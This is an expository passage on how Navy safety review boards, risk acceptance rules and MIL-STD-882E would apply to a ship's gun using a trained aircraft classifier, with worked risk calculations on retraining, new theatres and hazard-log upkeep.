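The Navy's detailed rules for its board are in NAVSEAINST 8020.6, an instruction that does not appear to be publicly available. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) is the fullest public account of what a programme submits, and it covers weapons that more than one service will use.

A safety data package is a detailed safety study of the weapon. In it, the programme describes the weapon and how it works, summarises the hazard analyses, explains how it tracks hazards, and attaches the signed risk acceptances. The programme also reports how many hazards it has found and whether each is open, closed or accepted. For each hazard, it gives the risk during the planned event, such as a sea trial, and the risk it eventually aims to reach.

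The guide requires little detail about software. A programme briefly describes what the software does, gives its version and, if the software is safety-critical, includes logic diagrams. For the gun, such a diagram would show the three conditions for firing, but a diagram of the classifier would look the same before and after training.

If the version number identifies only the fire control software, the developers could replace the classifier's weights without any visible change in the package. The programme should therefore record separate version numbers for the weights, the training recordings, the labels and the training settings.

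Smith (2015), in *Independent Safety Review Boards*, recommends that specialist panels meet before the main board, so the software panel would examine the gun's classifier first. At the main meeting, the presenters should concentrate on unresolved problems rather than those they have fixed. If they lack the data to answer a question, they should say so and accept an action to find out. This is especially good advice for a learned function, because nobody can work out from the weights how it will label a helicopter with its wheels down.

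The board can concur with the programme's request, for example to start shipboard testing, or it can issue findings. A finding is a problem the programme has to address, and it stays open until the board agrees to close it.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even with the board's concurrence, an official must sign to accept the risk. The Department of Defense's acquisition instructions specify how senior that official must be.

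| Risk | Who accepts it | Must the weapon's users agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive; in the Navy, the Assistant Secretary for Research, Development and Acquisition | Yes |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | No |

Under the 1998 rules, a programme manager could accept a Serious risk. The official accepting a risk must now sign before the programme exposes anyone to it, so the gun needs a signature before its first sea trial and another before it enters service.

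The users' agreement is a useful check only if they know what the analysis lacks. Nagy and Sivapragasam describe a sailor who assumes the AI weapon is safe and is unaware of the lack of safety rigor, and a programme manager who is under pressure to meet a military requirement. The programme should therefore show the gun users' representative which code analysis tasks it could not complete for the classifier.

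### What a board member should ask

Nagy and Sivapragasam also recorded 18 entries for NOSSA, mostly questions about assessing AI. They noted that board members knew an AI function could be safety-significant but had no set of tools for judging one. The table below paraphrases six of the questions and suggests what a useful answer for the gun would contain.

| Question | Useful answer for the example gun |
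|---|---|
| What limits confidence in the performance figures? | The number of independent encounters behind each figure, for each operating condition |
| Do the figures apply only in the context of the training data? | A list of aircraft types and conditions missing from the recordings |
| Should the board inspect the data separately from the analysis? | Yes, with an independent check of the labels, because a network can score perfectly against wrong ones |
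| How rigorous must the code used for training be? | Tests of that code, and a comparison of the errors when developers repeat the training |
| Could a technique other than AI do the job? | The kinds of contact that a written rule could handle |
| Will the system overload its processors, data links or storage? | The delay between picture and label when the radar is tracking its maximum number of contacts |

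NOSSA also wanted to know what the contract should say. If the Navy buys only the finished network, it may have no right to the recordings, and without them the board cannot have anyone check the labels. The programme has to settle these rights before it signs the contract, long before the first review.

Board members have different technical backgrounds, which affects how the numbers should be presented. The Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)* states that the center's industrial hygiene department has a seat on the board. A hygienist may know a lot about toxic fumes but little about neural networks. "Three errors in 150 encounters with damaged aircraft" is easier for such a member to question than "98% accuracy". Training would also help, and DeLuca and Vega (2024) list two Pentagon courses on AI in system safety engineering.

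NOSSA has since sponsored a set of tools. Green describes guidelines by Nagy with 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The tasks a programme carries out depend on the degree of confidence it needs. Each task consists of questions or considerations for the developers, so the board still has to decide which answers are good enough.

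### Which rules are binding

The main standard is still MIL-STD-882E, with its Change 1 of September 2023. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed that edition as the most current, and no MIL-STD-882F appears to have been issued. If a contract requires the standard but names no specific task, only sections 3 and 4 are mandatory, including the risk matrix and the software criticality table. The functional hazard analysis is a separate task, so it is binding only if the Navy names it in the contract.

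Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the purpose of Change 1 was to add requirements on reducing civilian harm, along with minor edits. None of the changes Hales lists concerns AI, so that gap remains. Under the new wording, engineers must identify any civilian harm requirements that apply to the gun, so they should analyse shots at civil aircraft as carefully as shots at friendly aircraft.

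The revision has been slow partly because public law requires federal agencies to prefer non-government standards where practical, so the Pentagon first had to consider using one. A working group identified 31 candidates in 2022 and found only one worth evaluating in full. The group rejected it in December, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and too little on hazard tracking.

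By October 2024, the group had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E. According to the Department of Defense, the Air Force will write MIL-STD-882F only if the group recommends it and a standards council approves, and will then publish it in increments. The January 2021 draft, with its AI criticality index, is therefore a poor guide to what programmes will have to do. In November 2025, *System Safety Engineering*, from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (OUSD(R&E)), still listed the update as work in progress.

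The Navy's instructions are binding on its programmes. Smith cites a 2008 edition of the review board's instruction. The broader explosives safety policy is more recent; its current edition dates from July 2022, according to GlobalSpec's *U.S. Navy Explosives Safety Management Program Policy Manual* (2022).

Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons is also binding. Its January 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The example gun would probably not need their approval, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. The gun would still need regression tests after any change, to check that the change had not weakened critical safety features.

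The Pentagon issued a binding manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and an advisory guidebook on developmental testing of AI in February 2025. The joint services' software safety guide is also advisory. NDIA notes that the services' review boards endorsed the original version in June 2016, and JS-SSA's Revision B of March 2018 appears to be the latest public version. A programme can require the guide's tasks only if it writes them into its contract.

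The US Army links safety certification to materiel release, its process for approving new equipment for soldiers. Mutuel distinguishes release for use by soldiers, for training, and for demonstrations or tests. Separate releases would suit a learned function well, because crews could train with a classifier and collect recordings before anyone relied on it in combat.

AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024) summarises Britain's general rule for AI in defence as requiring the Ministry of Defence's AI to comply with national and international law and to follow five principles, including human responsibility and reliability. The rule also gives guidance on safety and assurance throughout a system's life. Unlike MIL-STD-882E, it addresses AI directly. But because it covers all defence AI, it cannot specify how many damaged helicopters to test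 a gun on, so engineers still need an analysis of the particular weapon.

### When to repeat the analysis

Retraining can change the label of any contact, so engineers have to repeat the tests for every kind of contact, including those the developers did not mean to affect.

Other events can invalidate the evidence while the weights stay the same.

| Event | Do the weights change? | What engineers repeat first |
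|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain on new recordings | Yes | Checks of the new labels, then every stored test |
| Designers add a fifth label or a new task | Yes | The functional hazard analysis |
| Technicians replace the camera or update the radar | No | The interface questions, then tests on recordings from the new equipment |
| The Navy sends the ship to a new theatre | No | The list of conditions and how often each occurs |
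| An enemy or ally introduces a new aircraft | No | The search for hazards, then tests on that aircraft |
| A crew reports a surprising label | No | The hazard search for that kind of contact |

In each case, the engineers then recalculate the fault tree and the risk.

To see the effect of a new theatre, suppose that the developers have improved the classifier since the first calculations. In the bad condition, when an attack is under way and a damaged aircraft is returning, it now mislabels a friendly aircraft as "hostile drone" in 1 in 2,000 encounters. The rate in ordinary encounters is still 1 in 10,000. The probability of shooting down a friendly aircraft is about 2 in a million per friendly encounter, or 0.04% over the gun's 200 encounters. The risk is Serious, and the programme executive officer has accepted it.

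The Navy then sends the ship to a theatre where 20% of friendly encounters occur in the bad condition instead of 5%. Almost all the risk comes from those encounters, where the probability is now

0.20 × 0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.000008

This is 8 in a million per friendly encounter, or 0.16% over the life of the gun, so the risk becomes High even though nobody has changed the software. A different official now has to accept the risk.

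MIL-STD-882E already requires a programme office to watch for new hazards after a weapon enters service, including those caused by changed missions. But the people who plan a ship's movements may not know that the gun's safety evidence depends on where the ship operates. The risk acceptance should list the sea areas, aircraft types and sensor versions that the evidence covers, so that a captain can tell when the ship is about to operate outside those limits.

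### Keeping the hazard log up to date

A hazard log is the programme's record of each hazard, its causes, its current risk and what people have done about it. For a learned function, each entry should also give the version of the weights that the engineers tested. If they closed the helicopter hazard for one version, they should reopen it when the developers retrain the network and close it only after repeating the tests on the new version.

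The ship can collect some evidence automatically. Whenever the classifier labels a contact "hostile drone" and the contact then sends a valid friendly reply, the classifier has almost certainly made a mistake. The gun should save the picture, the radar data, the label and the reply, and the programme should add the case to the log. These records will be biased because they come only from aircraft with working transponders, and so leave out the damaged aircraft without them, which matter most.

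Wrong labels will also be rare. At the improved classifier's error rates, the fleet's 50 guns would mislabel a friendly aircraft as hostile about once in the 10,000 friendly encounters of their combined lifetime. The programme should therefore also log weaker signals, such as a hostile label that lasted half a second, an operator's veto, or a warning from the monitor for unfamiliar contacts. Somebody has to investigate these entries before the developers use them for training, because a veto may have been the operator's mistake.

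According to Green, a safety team's duties include managing the hazard log and sitting on the configuration control board, which approves changes to a system. If the programme treats retrained weights as a change that needs approval, the safety team can then stop them from reaching a ship without new tests.

### Retraining the gun for a new drone

An enemy starts using a drone that hovers and has a large rotor. The gun's classifier recognises it only 60% of the time and labels it "clutter" the rest of the time. The developers add 2,000 pictures of the drone and retrain. The new version recognises the drone 95% of the time, but it is also more likely to mistake friendly helicopters for drones.

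In this invented example, helicopters make up a tenth of friendly encounters in both ordinary and bad conditions, and the error rates for all other friendly aircraft stay the same.

| | Accepted version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| New drones recognised | 60% | 95% |
| Friendly helicopters labelled "hostile drone", ordinary encounters | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Friendly helicopters labelled "hostile drone", bad condition | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
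| Mishap probability per friendly encounter | 2 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Mishap probability over the life of one gun | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Risk | Serious | High |

A general test could easily miss the problem, because the retrained version has about a 30% chance of making no errors on 3,000 friendly encounters with the usual mix of conditions. But the engineers still have recordings of the 2,400 trials in the bad condition from the original safety case, and about 240 of those show helicopters. A computer can replay the recordings to the new version in hours, so the engineers do not have to fly the trials again. They can expect about five wrong labels on the helicopter trials, and the chance of seeing none is under 1%.

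After the replay, the developers can add more helicopter recordings and retrain again, which requires another full replay. Alternatively, the gun can run both versions and require the operator's approval whenever the old version labels a target "friendly aircraft" and the new one labels it "hostile drone". Suppose the operator wrongly approves 20% of such shots in the bad condition, as in the earlier example of a monitor, and the old version correctly labels every helicopter that it does not label hostile. The mishap probability then falls to about 4 in a million, and the risk returns to Serious.

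This estimate does not assume that the two versions make independent errors, because they cannot both label a friendly helicopter hostile more often than the old version does alone. The gun would still fire automatically on the new drones that the old version labels "clutter", so it would keep most of the benefit of retraining. The drawbacks are a second network to run and maintain, and a slower response to any drone that the old version labels a friendly aircraft.

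### Fast updates or full review

Delay can also kill people. Suppose ten of the new drones attack the ship each month, one in 50 of those that the classifier misses gets through the ship's other defences, and each one that gets through kills five people. The old version would lead to an average of 0.4 deaths a month and the retrained version to 0.05, so each month of delay would lead to an average of 0.35 more deaths.

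If the month includes ten friendly encounters in the bad condition and a helicopter carries four people, the retrained version's extra errors add about 0.006 expected deaths. On these figures, the Navy should install the update even without the repair, although the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft rises to High. An official who saw only that rating in the risk matrix might refuse the update, so the programme should present both hazards together.

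However, the calculation depends on knowing the helicopter error rate. If nobody had replayed the stored trials, the retrained version might have mislabelled every helicopter in the bad condition. That would cause about 0.32 deaths a month and cancel nearly all the benefit. The figures support updating quickly after a replay, which takes hours, but not without one.

A full review would look for problems that a replay cannot reveal. The 2,000 pictures of the new drone might come from only 12 flights. If errors on pictures from the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, the pictures provide about as much evidence as 24 independent trials, and the true recognition rate could be nearer 80% than 95%. The people who labelled the pictures may have rushed. The enemy may even have flown its drones like helicopters, hoping the Navy would train on the recordings. Crews also learn when to distrust a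 classifier, and that knowledge may not apply to the next version.

Frequent updates also gradually weaken the replay as a test, because developers can keep retraining until a version passes. An independent team should keep some of the stored trials secret and regularly add new ones.

The board could review the update procedure in advance instead of holding a full meeting for every new version. US regulators already let medical device manufacturers get a plan for future changes to a model approved beforehand. The Navy could adapt the letter data packages Smith describes, which programmes already use to request a board's concurrence when no formal meeting is needed.

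For the gun, the letter would contain the replay results for each kind of aircraft, the check of the new labels, and a tested way to return to the old version. The programme would need a full review if the upper bound on any group's error rate exceeded the accepted limit, if the developers added a label or a new source of data, or if the ship moved beyond the conditions in the risk acceptance. The retrained version needs a full review because the upper bound on its helicopter error rate exceeds the limit. In wartime, the programme could ask the responsible official to accept the higher risk for a fixed period, with the two-version rule in place, while the board carries out the review.
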